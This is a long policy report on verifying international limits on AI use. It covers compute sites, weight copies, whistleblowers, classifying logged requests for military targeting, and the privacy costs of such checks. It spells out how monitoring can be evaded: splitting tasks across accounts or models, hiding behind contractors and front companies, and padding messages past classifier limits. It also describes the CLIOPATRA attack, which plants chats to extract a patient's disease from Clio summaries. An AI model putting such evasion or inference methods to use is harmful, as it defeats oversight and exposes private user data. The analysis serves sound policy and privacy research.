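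Satellites would probably not detect the heat of a working underwater site, except in calm, shallow water. The verifier would have a better chance of detecting the site during construction. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure vessels, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues consider underground or disguised sites on land more likely than underwater ones. Their analysis covers training. Serving a model would be easier underwater, because the failure of one group of chips does not stop the others.

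A verifier that suspects a site needs the right to visit it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse. No member has ever used this power, so the convention provides a legal model but no evidence of how such inspections would work in practice.

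### Copies that leave no record

The container at the army base needs weights as well as chips. An operator can copy a one-terabyte model to a single hard drive without leaving a trace on the original. The gateway would detect an unexplained terabyte leaving over the network, but not a copy made before the gateway was installed or one that an employee carried out on a drive. Even an honest declaration would omit a copy stolen without the operator's knowledge. Encrypting the weights so that only approved chips can read them would help only if the operator does so before the first copy leaves.

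Open-weight models, which anyone can download, remove even these obstacles. Someone who runs one on their own machines has no provider, so there is no account and no log unless they keep one themselves. Eight H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold a 400-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per weight, which takes up 200 gigabytes. At the invented operator's average speed, the chips could answer about 580,000 requests a day, nearly six times as many as the army office sends. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of this size, and notes that AI systems are "trivially copyable" and that smaller systems can run on consumer hardware.

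The operator declared that none of its *customers* uses the model to select military targets. This would remain true if an army ran its own copy, because the army would not be a customer. A government could promise that its forces use no copy of any model for this purpose, but a verifier searching for chips could not confirm it, since a handful of chips would be enough to run one. Limits on large-scale training or mass deployment are more realistic, because those activities need thousands of chips.

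### What people can reveal

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 300 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 95% chance of at least one report. With 20 people, the chance would be 18%. Assuming independence is generous, because a government would choose loyal people for secret work and watch them closely.

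Baker and colleagues suggest ways to make whistleblowing safer. The operator would regularly send relevant staff to a building that the verifier controls, and every visit would last the same time so that whistleblowers did not stand out. There, employees could read the parts of the declaration about their own work on a computer that both sides supervise. An engineer who knew that the research cluster had spent a month on something other than its declared work could then report the discrepancy, even if they had not known beforehand that it was a violation. The operator might send impostors or leave people out, so the verifier would compare the staff list with publications and other public information.

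Rewards could also encourage reports. Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays 10–30% of collected penalties and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to people who report on their own government, and to their families. Rewards can attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only for claims that the verifier can confirm independently.

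Interviews may also expose people who did not intend to reveal anything, for example when colleagues contradict each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. Scher lists polygraphs as a possible tool but notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening, so a suspicious result could at most justify further questions. States can also use their intelligence services, which do not need the other side's cooperation. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

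Evidence from people is available sooner than the technical checks, and it can expose attempts to defeat those checks, since someone has to open the servers or falsify the logs. But Baker and colleagues rate its effectiveness as unclear, and expect it to weaken as AI systems take over more of the engineering work. Running a copied model also takes far fewer people than developing one. In the case of the container, the most useful witnesses might be the officers who receive the lists of targets and may never have met an AI engineer.

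## Judging what the model was used for

The last line of the invented declaration says that none of the operator's customers uses the model to select military targets. The checks on customers, chips, logs and software narrow down where a violation could be, but somebody still has to look at what customers asked for and judge why they wanted it. Outside verifiers have few methods for this. Avellar and Grunewald describe ten checks on chip exports, of which six concern where the chips are and only two concern what buyers do with them. They rate three of the location checks as highly effective, but neither of the checks on use.

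Most of the relevant evidence comes from AI companies, which have sorted millions of conversations by subject and purpose to learn how people use their products. Their studies are good evidence that software can sort conversations cheaply at a large scale, but much weaker evidence that it could find a rare use that a customer is trying to hide.

### From a record to a purpose

The simplest evidence comes from the account. A hospital's contract may limit it to clinical work, and the operator can check whether the account's volume, working hours and connected software fit that use. These checks take little effort because nobody has to read any requests, but they test only whether the account's activity fits the declared customer.

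Automated classifiers score each request, usually to block or flag text that breaks a provider's rules. They are fast enough to cover all traffic, but they often react to superficial features. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), a paper from Anthropic, compared the company's classifiers with ratings by one of its general-purpose models. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with job applications, questions about network programming, and the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons. They missed many translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of a group of conversations in which users wanted unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. A classifier for military targeting would probably make similar mistakes with war games and news reports.

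A general-purpose model can also read a sampled conversation and answer a fixed question about it. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reproduces a typical instruction to decide whether the user's last message is likely to be part of their work and reply with only a 1 or a 0. One example, rewriting a complaint to a personnel department, counts as work, while another, asking whether ice reduces pimples, does not. A verifier could ask a similar question about military targets, running the model on log entries at the isolated site where replays would take place.

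The two sides would first have to define the forbidden use. Forecasting the weather for an air raid might count as selecting a target, and so might identifying an incoming missile to shoot it down. If the agreement leaves such cases open, two honest inspectors could disagree about whether the same request is forbidden.

### What the usage studies measured

Anthropic's Clio system sorts conversations without having staff read them. A model briefly describes the task in each conversation, a program groups similar descriptions, and a model names the groups and arranges them from broad to narrow. Tamkin and colleagues ran it on 1 million conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing.

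Sorting 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, reading 30,000 log entries would cost about $15, and reading all 10 billion of the hypothetical operator's daily requests would cost about $4.9 million a day.

Anthropic later began measuring purpose directly. For the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its models, it had Claude answer the same questions about every sampled conversation, including whether it was for work, education or personal use (Anthropic, 2026). According to iAfrica's *Anthropic Economic Index Finds AI Use Concentrated in Coding*, the sample was 1 million consumer interactions and 1 million API calls by businesses.

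Even honestly reported figures of this kind change a lot. In Anthropic's March 2026 edition, coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of consumer conversations in three months, partly because of winter holidays, and personal use had risen from 35% to 42%. A verifier watching the totals could not detect an army office that accounts for 0.001% of requests.

OpenAI's study is the most open about its errors. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations and had models label them without any person reading them. To test the labels, they had people label 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

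κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

κ measures agreement beyond chance. If two people agree on 90% of labels and would agree on 70% by chance, κ is 0.67. The model's κ with the most common human label was 0.83 for whether a message was work-related and 0.56 for its topic. When two people matched messages to a list of 332 work activities, their κ was below 0.4.

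Two smaller studies suggest that the choice of categories matters a great deal. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) used categories chosen to be independent of the surrounding conversation, such as a student correcting or thanking the model. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), annotators made more subjective judgements, for instance about the relationship between user and chatbot.

| Study | Size | What the model labelled | Reliability |
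|---|---|---|---|
| *Clio* | 1 million conversations | Task or topic | 94% accuracy on artificial conversations |
| Chatterji and colleagues | About 1.1 million messages | Work or not; topic | κ of 0.83 for work and 0.56 for topic |
| *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* | 10,536 messages | 42 kinds of interaction | κ of 0.75 to 0.91 |
| *Bowling with ChatGPT* | About 138,000 conversations | Topic, relationship, personal data and others | 76.8% accuracy; human annotators agreed 83.8% of the time |

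Judging a purpose is more like assigning the subjective labels, because the answer often depends on facts outside the message. If trained annotators with no stake in the result disagree on one label in six, inspectors from two rival states will probably disagree more often.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each studied their own customers and published totals that outsiders cannot recompute. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's study, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella instead paid users for their records. They collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and sorted them using both OpenAI's list of 24 topics and a program that formed its own groups from the conversations. The program found uses that OpenAI's list merges into general categories, such as religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. None of the 24 topics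 is military, so a classifier using the list could file a request to plan a raid under how-to advice.

The companies' studies also leave out many of the customers who matter most here. Chatterji and colleagues excluded business accounts and users who had opted out of training on their messages. The published Clio results exclude business customers too. Anthropic's internal safety investigations cover part of the API traffic but skip some organisations with zero-retention agreements, the terms Palantir sought. When Anthropic uses Clio to study general usage, the system protects privacy by discarding any group of conversations that comes from only a few accounts, so a single army office would not appear in the results.

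An operator's own usage report is therefore another declaration that needs verifying. To use the method as a check, the verifier would have to draw the sample from the committed log, agree with the operator on which model reads it and what question the model is given, and run that model on a machine the verifier trusts.

### Three true flags among 300 false ones

Suppose 0.01% of all requests are forbidden, and the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the verifier draws 30,000 requests, about three of them will be forbidden.

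- True flags: 30,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9 = 2.7
- False flags: 30,000 × 0.9999 × 0.01 ≈ 300

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. An honest operator would also produce about 300 flags, and that number would often vary by 17 in either direction by chance, so the total doesn't help distinguish an honest operator from a dishonest one.

The example makes the verifier's task easier, because 0.01% of the invented operator's traffic is 1 million requests a day, while the army office in the earlier examples sends only 100,000. A sample of 30,000 requests has only a 26% chance of including any from that office.

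A flag raises the odds that a request is forbidden by a factor of 90, which is the catch rate (0.9) divided by the false-alarm rate (0.01). Since the odds start at about 1 to 10,000, they rise only to about 1 to 111. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless request in 11,000.

To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, testers would need to run about 30,000 harmless requests without a single false alarm. That is about 200 times as many messages as OpenAI's annotators labelled. The test requests would also have to resemble the operator's traffic. Another study of donated conversations, *How people use ChatGPT*, found that WildChat, the source of OpenAI's test messages, overstates the share of programming by a factor of four to seven.

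### Reviewing flags and whole accounts

A second review could cut the 303 flagged requests to five or six, few enough for investigators to examine thoroughly. This assumes that the second reader has the same error rates as the classifier and that its mistakes are independent of the classifier's. About 2.4 of the remaining flags would be true and 3 false.

The second reader's mistakes may not be independent of the classifier's, though, when both see the same text. If the second reader repeated half of the classifier's false alarms, 150 would remain. A reviewer who also has the customer file, or the requests before and after the flagged one, is more likely to correct the classifier's mistake than one who sees only the same text. Anthropic works roughly this way. According to Tamkin and colleagues, a few authorised employees review suspicious groups of conversations, and the company does not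 ban accounts automatically because of a Clio group. If a verifier did this, each review would also expose innocent customers' requests to more people.

Judging whole accounts changes the numbers more than a second review does. Suppose the operator has a million accounts and the verifier's classifier reads 200 requests from each.

| Share of the account's requests that are forbidden | Expected flags in 200 | Chance of at least 10 flags |
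|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.004% |
| 1% | About 4 | Less than 1% |
| 10% | About 20 | More than 99% |
| All | 180 | Practically 100% |

With a threshold of ten flags, the army office would certainly come under suspicion, and so would about 40 in every million honest accounts, by chance. Reading 200 million requests would cost about $98,000 at Clio's price. However, an army could probably avoid detection by sending its requests through a large contractor's account, where they might make up 1% of the traffic.

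The calculation also wrongly assumes that false flags fall at random. The mistakes that Tamkin and colleagues found came in clusters, such as the Dungeons & Dragons conversations. A studio that makes war games might cross the threshold every day. The verifier could clear the studio once using its customer file, but a front company would naturally pose as such a studio.

Microsoft's researchers used account-level context for a milder purpose in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026). They had a model describe each user, including a student's field of study, and then gave it this description when it labelled each of the user's conversations. The same step could help a verifier interpret an ambiguous request, as long as the customer's other requests were honest.

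Some abuse is visible only when accounts are examined together. Clio found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Clio also led investigators to accounts that were reselling access without permission, which is also relevant to checking the customer list.

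The closest published example of enforcing a ban on a particular use comes from the months before the 2024 US elections. Anthropic, which bans political campaigning with its models, had Claude pick out conversations about US politics and voting, used Clio to group them, and had staff review the groups. After closer checks it removed some accounts, mostly for ordinary campaign work such as writing promotional material. This shows that the procedure can find people who make little effort to hide. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot prove a behaviour absent and is not useful for finding a single extreme case.

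### When the text does not reveal the purpose

Better classifiers and reviews would reduce these errors, but the harder problem is a request whose text fits a permitted and a forbidden purpose equally well. The multiplier in the odds formula is then 1, so reading the request adds nothing to what the verifier already knew about the customer.

OpenAI's data suggest that military and civilian users often ask models for similar kinds of help. Chatterji and colleagues ranked the activities of users in different occupations, drawing on about 40,000 people. Among users in military occupations, the most frequent were getting information, interpreting it for others, and making decisions and solving problems. Engineers had the same three in the same order. The ranking includes private use and its categories are very broad, so it doesn't prove that the two groups write similar requests. Narrower labels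 can also fail to separate military from civilian work. For example, "data analysis" could describe work on a drug trial or a missile test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that Anthropic examined 207,049 sessions in a study of research use, and that data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions.

A customer can also divide a forbidden task into harmless parts. An army could ask the model to

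- translate a batch of messages;
- put the places and times they mention into a table;
- remove duplicate rows;
- sort the table by a column of scores.

A charity tracking refugees might send the same four requests. The army could also use a different account or a different company's model for each step, and do the final sorting in a spreadsheet. Tamkin and colleagues say a basic limit of Clio is that it may miss misuse spread across requests to different models. Clio linked the search-engine accounts because their requests were similar, but the parts of a divided task may have nothing in common.

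An evader can also exploit limits on how much text a classifier can read. OpenAI's classifier received a message and up to ten earlier ones, each cut to 5,000 characters, so it could miss a sentence naming an army unit deep in a long report. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, the model failed to process conversations that were too long. A verifier would have to treat unreadable entries as failed checks, because otherwise customers could hide a use by writing long messages.

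The log does not record what happens after an answer leaves the data centre. In the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic introduced a classifier that labels the output of each conversation, but acknowledged that it had lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside user sessions. It added a survey, which had 9,700 respondents according to Business Standard's *35% of Claude users see AI doing most of their work*. A survey can help a company understand cooperative customers, but an army hiding a forbidden use would not answer truthfully.

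Software is the hardest kind of output to judge. A customer might ask the model for a program that ranks locations by several weighted factors, as a delivery company might, and then use the program to rank targets for years without sending the model another request. The parties would have to decide whether this counts as using the model to select targets. If it does, the log can rarely show it.

Logged text is even less informative for agents, because much of their work happens inside other programs. The log may show that an agent read a table, ranked its rows and sent the result to a program called "scheduler", which might assign operating theatres or artillery. The records that would show which belong to that program's owner, who may be outside the agreement.

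Agents are in one respect easier to check than chatbots, because a good record names every program they connect to. If an agent delivers an answer directly to another system, the record shows which one, but it doesn't show where a chatbot user copies an answer. This advantage disappears if the agent has a general tool such as a web browser, or saves a file that another program collects.

### Wordings that a verifier can check

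Logged text often doesn't show what the model was used for, so the parties would do better to write the declaration in a way that makes a violation show up as an unlisted name, hash or connection.

| Wording | How a verifier could check it | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Only the listed hospitals hold accounts | Compare customer files, payments and log entries with the list | Hospitals that pass answers on, or forward others' requests |
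| Only the listed model versions serve customers | Replay log entries and check certificates | Copies running elsewhere |
| Agents can connect only to the listed programs | Check that the certified serving software blocks all others | What the listed programs do with the results |
| No defence ministry or listed contractor holds an account | Trace the ownership of accounts | Front companies and unlisted contractors |
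| An agreed filter screens every request | Check certificates, and run the filter again on samples | Requests that the filter fails to recognise |
| No customer uses the model to select military targets | Combine the checks above with readings of sampled requests and accounts | Disguised or divided tasks, and later use |
| The model provides no military benefit | No workable check | Almost everything |

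The last wording fails even without deception, because armies cook meals, repair lorries and fill in tax forms, and a model that makes a country's civilian industry more productive also helps its army. Even a weaker promise of "no military use" would be false for any mass-market service. OpenAI's ranking includes a row for military occupations, whose members were using ordinary consumer accounts, with at least 100 users for each activity listed.

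Lists of what is allowed work better than lists of what is forbidden. Petrie and colleagues expect it to be hard to list every worrying AI capability in advance, and a list of worrying uses would be incomplete too. If the declaration permits only certain customers and programs, anything else is a violation, and the verifier doesn't have to judge anybody's intentions. But such a list suits a hospital service better than a service that answers 10 billion requests a day from the general public.

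An operator could make different claims for different services. For a model version with sensitive capabilities, it could declare a short list of customers and a fixed set of connected programs, and commit to storing the log for a long time. For the mass service, it could declare the model version, the filter and that it excludes defence organisations, and let the verifier check a sample of accounts for signs of military work. The verifier would have to accept that small or well-disguised military uses of the mass service might continue.

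This approach also reduces what the verifier has to prove. If an army office sends its requests through a hospital's account, proving a breach of a declaration about purpose requires evidence that the requests were used to select targets, and the office can claim that it was ranking supply deliveries. If the declaration instead says that no defence organisation uses the service, directly or through someone else's account, the verifier only has to show that the office sent the requests.

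## Limiting what the checks reveal about customers and companies

To show that an army office sent requests through a hospital's account, a verifier has to open the hospital's records. Most of those records will concern patients, and the verifier will see them even if its suspicion is wrong. The other checks also reveal information that operators and customers normally keep private.

| Check | What it can expose | Who could learn it |
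|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Names, owners, payments and volume of use | Auditors, regulators and, if providers pool their records, competitors |
| Power and network readings | When the operator trains models, and for how long | Whoever reads the meters |
| Inference logs | Whole conversations, with account and time | The operator's staff, courts, hackers, and the verifier for entries it opens |
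| Replay | Weights, batch settings, and how the operator splits a model across chips | Anyone who gets data out of the replay computers |
| Attestation | Software versions, including any with known flaws | The verifier |
| Chip counts and site searches | A map of a country's data centres, with their size and spare capacity | The verifier, and any government it shares the map with |
| Reading requests for their purpose | What customers do, including innocent ones whose requests look suspicious | The reviewers |

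Batch settings are a trade secret because they help a competitor estimate the operator's cost per answer. A map of data centres would help an enemy choose what to bomb or hack. Governments also have secrets, which raise separate problems.

### A stored log is a target

A log can harm customers even if no verifier reads it, because a dishonest employee, a foreign intelligence service or a court could obtain data that the operator had kept only for the verifier. In 30 days the invented operator would store 300 billion entries, or about 3.75 petabytes. Stealing all of that would be difficult, but the entries for a hospital that sends 100,000 requests a day would take up only 37.5 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

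The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement over its use of their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep ChatGPT and API outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to hold the data it had already set aside. The order did not affect API customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had stored nothing for them.

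The publishers then asked for 120 million chats. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted (Lee 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to hand over only the chats that a keyword search linked to the publishers' works. Wang rejected this in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. He considered the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting use of the material sufficient protection for users.

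OpenAI had objected that each of the 20 million records was a whole conversation. According to the French report *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance*, OpenAI compared this to listening to an entire private discussion instead of a five-second snippet. Removing names helps less with long conversations, since a person's job, town and illness together may identify them. Stein noted that OpenAI legally owned the logs and that users had submitted their messages voluntarily. He also said courts do not have to choose the least intrusive way to obtain evidence.

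An operator can also use its customers' privacy as an excuse to withhold records. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI for deleting logs and concealing its search tools. They allege that OpenAI had already collected about 78 million anonymised chats for its own use while arguing that producing a sample would be burdensome and endanger privacy (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*). They also say that OpenAI removed so much from the sample of 20 million chats that it was "unusable". OpenAI denies breaking the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI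 quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

If a court with power over both parties needs more than a year to settle such a dispute, two rival states would probably have more trouble settling one. Before the first inspection, they would have to agree on what the operator may remove from an entry and how the verifier can check that the operator removed nothing else.

### Contracts that leave nothing to inspect

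Some customers avoid the risk through zero-retention agreements. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, which it must report by law. These terms do not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

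Anthropic chose the opposite policy for its most capable models, keeping logs for 30 days. Axios quotes a risk report in which the company predicted that this rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under the rule, the latest two added on 9 November 2026. However, eligible customers can temporarily use three of them without retention for internal applications.

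Anthropic and OpenAI are developing ways to monitor use without holding customers' text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system designed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. A customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans them for signs of serious misuse and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, can also scan logs that the customer stores, but OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert.

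This difference matters to a verifier. If Anthropic's software looked for military targeting, a warning about an army office would go to the army. With OpenAI's design, OpenAI would at least learn that an alert had occurred, and a verifier could ask how many there had been. But neither company built its system for outside inspectors, and a customer that holds the only copy of the text can delete it.

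Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* describes a more restrictive design, which lets WhatsApp offer features such as message summaries without letting Meta or WhatsApp read the messages. In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, Christakis and Swire (2026) ask whether chatbot companies can and should adopt the same architecture, and what that would mean for safety and liability. If they did, a verifier could no longer ask the operator to open a log entry and would have to rely on attestation that an agreed filter had screened the requests.

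### European limits on keeping logs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and often gives people the right to have it erased. A legal duty to keep the data can override that right, but the duty has to come from EU or national law, so a company's promise to a foreign inspector would not be enough. Article 48 generally lets a foreign court or authority enforce a demand for personal data only under an international agreement. Two governments could meet both requirements by making the log mandatory in a treaty and then in domestic law.

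Even then, the EU's Court of Justice might object. In Digital Rights Ireland (2014), it struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's calls and messages for six months to two years. Those records showed who had contacted whom and when, but not what they said. The court later allowed such blanket retention only against a serious threat to national security, for a limited time and with independent review. An inference log also contains the text, so a permanent log of every request would probably be harder to defend.

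By contrast, the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and companies must keep those records for at least six months unless other laws, such as data protection law, provide otherwise. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules, including these, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A general chatbot does not normally count as high-risk, so the Act would not require the invented operator to log all 10 billion daily requests.

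### Hashes, samples and totals

Hashes hide the text, but the verifier also receives the number of entries each minute. Over a year, these counts form a detailed record of demand that shows product launches and outages. The operator could add blank entries so that every batch has the same size. If half the entries were blank, the verifier would have to open about 6,000 to read 3,000 real ones.

Random sampling exposes very little about most customers. If the verifier samples 3,000 of 10 billion daily requests, a customer who sends ten requests a day has about a 0.1% chance of having one opened within a year. If each replay needs the whole batch of 32, the chance rises to about 3.4%, and the operator hands over up to 35 million requests a year. That exceeds the number of chats in the copyright case, although those were whole conversations. Software that makes each answer independent of its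 batch would protect privacy as well as simplify replay.

For other questions, a verifier may need only totals. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes two ways to add up data without exposing individual contributions, one using shielded hardware and the other cryptography. But an exact total can still reveal something about one person or company. Even if the rules allow totals only for groups of at least 50 accounts, a verifier could ask how many requests 50 hospitals sent, ask again with one more hospital included, and subtract to find how many that hospital sent.

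### Getting a patient's illness out of a summary

Anthropic's Clio protects users by setting a minimum size for its groups of conversations and instructing its models to omit personal details. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested an attack on a local copy of Clio, using 100 invented medical chats, each hidden among 1,000 real chats from a public collection. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. It submitted 49 chats designed to be grouped with the patient's chat and to make the group's description reveal the disease.

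The table shows how often the attack succeeded with different models running inside Clio. Guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone gave the right disease 22% of the time.

| Models inside Clio | Disease found by text search | Disease found with a language model's help | Share of chats where the attacker gave a confident answer | Confident answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
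| Gemma | 37% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 37% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The minimum group size of 50 gave no protection because the attacker supplied the other 49 chats. The instructions to omit personal details also worked poorly. When Claude summarised a single chat, the patient's disease still appeared in 49% of summaries and their gender in 53%.

The attack became less effective as the number of chats grew. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attacker could confidently identify the disease in 26% of chats when Clio analysed 1,000, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. Clio normally analyses far more than that, so the risk to an average user is probably small. However, in the 2% of chats where the attacker was confident, its answers were always right, while a guess without Clio was right about half the time.

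The main tests left out Clio's final step, in which a model checks each description for personal details. Annamalai and colleagues tested this step separately and found it unreliable. In August 2026, Anthropic began a pilot that lets outside researchers study usage data through Clio. The company reported that hired testers had failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not cover outsiders who plant chats and then read the published results.

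A verifier could easily be that outsider. It may already have opened accounts under ordinary names to test whether the operator logs every request, and a rival government could afford thousands more. Clio's protections may be adequate for a company's own statistics, but they are too weak for descriptions that a hostile government would read.

### Adding noise to the answers

Differential privacy limits mathematically how much an answer can reveal about any one account. The program that computes the answer adds random noise, so that including or removing an account hardly changes the probability of any result:

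Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

*M* is the program, *D* and *D*′ are two sets of records that differ by one account, and *S* is any set of possible results. A smaller *ε* (epsilon) gives stronger privacy protection.

Suppose a filter has flagged 40 of the operator's million accounts, and the verifier asks how many. One account can change the count by at most 1, so the program adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/*ε*. With *ε* = 0.5, the reported count is within 6 of the true count 95% of the time, so the verifier might see 37 or 44. With *ε* = 0.1, the margin grows to 30, which makes the answer nearly useless.

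In return, the answer reveals very little about any one company. Since *e*<sup>0.5</sup> is about 1.65, an observer who thought there was a 1% chance that a certain company was among the flagged accounts could raise that estimate to at most 1.6%.

The same limit makes the method useless for finding a single violator. In the earlier example, a classifier's flag multiplied the odds that a request was forbidden by 90, while this answer can change the odds for one account by at most a factor of 1.65. Differential privacy is better suited to questions about large shares. If the program counts at most 100,000 requests per account per day, it can report the hospitals' share of all traffic to within about 0.006 percentage points. That margin is about six times the army office's 100,000 requests, so it is too large to detect them.

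USENIX's *PEPR '26 Conference Program* (2026) includes a talk on Urania, Google's system for summarising chatbot use with differential privacy. Urania protects the grouping of conversations and the choice of keywords as well as the counts. This makes it a better basis than Clio for statistics that two governments would share, though it would probably omit rare uses.

Repeating a question weakens the protection, because the noise averages out. The values of *ε* add up, so ten answers at 0.1 each give a combined *ε* of up to 1. The parties therefore have to agree on a total, known as a privacy budget, and the verifier gets no more answers after reaching it.

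### Counting what a yes or no reveals

A single pass-or-fail verdict reveals at most one bit of information, but *n* verdicts can distinguish between 2<sup>*n*</sup> possibilities. If a verifier could ask anything, it could use 20 questions to find which of a million accounts had sent a certain text, by asking each time whether the account was in the first half of the remaining list.

The isolated replay site has the same weakness, because the verifier could set its computers to fail entries on purpose. If one entry in 100,000 fails because of a faulty disk, a day's 3,000 results from an honest verifier carry about half a bit of information on average. A dishonest verifier could send out 3,000 bits in the same number of results by choosing which entries fail.

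A query budget limits this abuse by fixing in advance which questions the verifier may ask and how many answers it may receive. The rule for releasing answers makes a large difference.

| Rule for 3,000 replays a day | Possible outcomes | Most information released per day |
|---|---|---|
| A separate result for every entry | 2<sup>3,000</sup> | 3,000 bits |
| Separate results, stopping at the first failure | 3,001 | 11.6 bits |
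| One verdict for the whole day | 2 | 1 bit |

Under the second rule, two days of results could still single out one account in a million. But for that to happen, the verifier's computers would normally have to report a failure on both days, which would look odd if honest faults cause only about 11 failures a year. The third rule reveals the least, but the verifier does not learn which entry failed, so the parties would need a procedure for following up a reported failure.

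Even one bit of information can be valuable, so a budget also has to restrict who chooses the entries. Random picks reveal little about any one customer, while picks from a single suspected account expose that customer the most. One compromise would be to allow a few targeted picks each year, each with a stated reason.

OpenAI's safety alerts raise the same problem. An alert that gave one of ten categories and one of four severity levels, for example, would carry up to 5.3 bits, and 1,000 reviews of one customer could reveal up to 5,300 bits. Shiina and colleagues say that cumulative disclosure from repeated reviews remains an open issue. Their system records each disclosure for the user to see but does not limit the total.

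Shiina and colleagues also demonstrated a way to investigate a suspicious case without handing over the conversation. An AI agent inside the shielded machine read the saved messages and sent the provider a short report on what had gone wrong that left out the user's secret. The system logged the report so that the user could check it. A verifier could use such an agent to examine flagged requests, but this was a single demonstration with invented data. The experiments on Clio suggest that a customer, or a verifier with planted accounts, could write text that manipulates the agent.

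### How much checking is proportionate

The strongest objection to these checks is that, even without leaks, a system that can find military users can also find dissidents. A one-line instruction can ask a model whether a request concerns military targets, and replacing "military targets" with "protests" would sort a whole population's conversations by that subject. People also tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Once a treaty has made operators keep the logs, a government needs only a new law, or a secret reinterpretation of an old one, to use them for something else. After 2001 the US government used a law on terrorism investigations to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The public learned of this in 2013, and Congress ended the programme in 2015.

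Baker and colleagues share part of this concern. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power. They propose to

- confine checks to computing that uses thousands of chips for several months;
- vet network taps and sensors thoroughly and restrict what they can do;
- require several parties to approve any enforcement that works through the chips themselves.

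The case for such narrow checks is that they don't affect universities, small companies or people running models at home. They would also give governments an alternative to cruder measures. Baker and colleagues suggest, for instance, that instead of banning sales to whole countries, the United States could sell more AI chips abroad if it could verify how buyers used them.

However, the threshold does not protect the customers of large operators. A popular chatbot runs on thousands of chips, so a rule meant for large-scale computing could cover the conversations of hundreds of millions of people. Their privacy depends on what the verifier is trying to find out. Testing which model is running takes about 3,000 log entries a day, and the verifier needs only the test result. Looking for military users by reading 200 requests from each of a million accounts would mean reading 200 million requests.

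The smaller check seems proportionate to a serious danger that both sides recognise. The larger check is hard to justify for a mass service, especially since an army could evade it by hiding its requests in a contractor's traffic. It would be more acceptable for a restricted service with few customers, who could agree to inspection in their contracts.

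## Making the checks acceptable to rival governments

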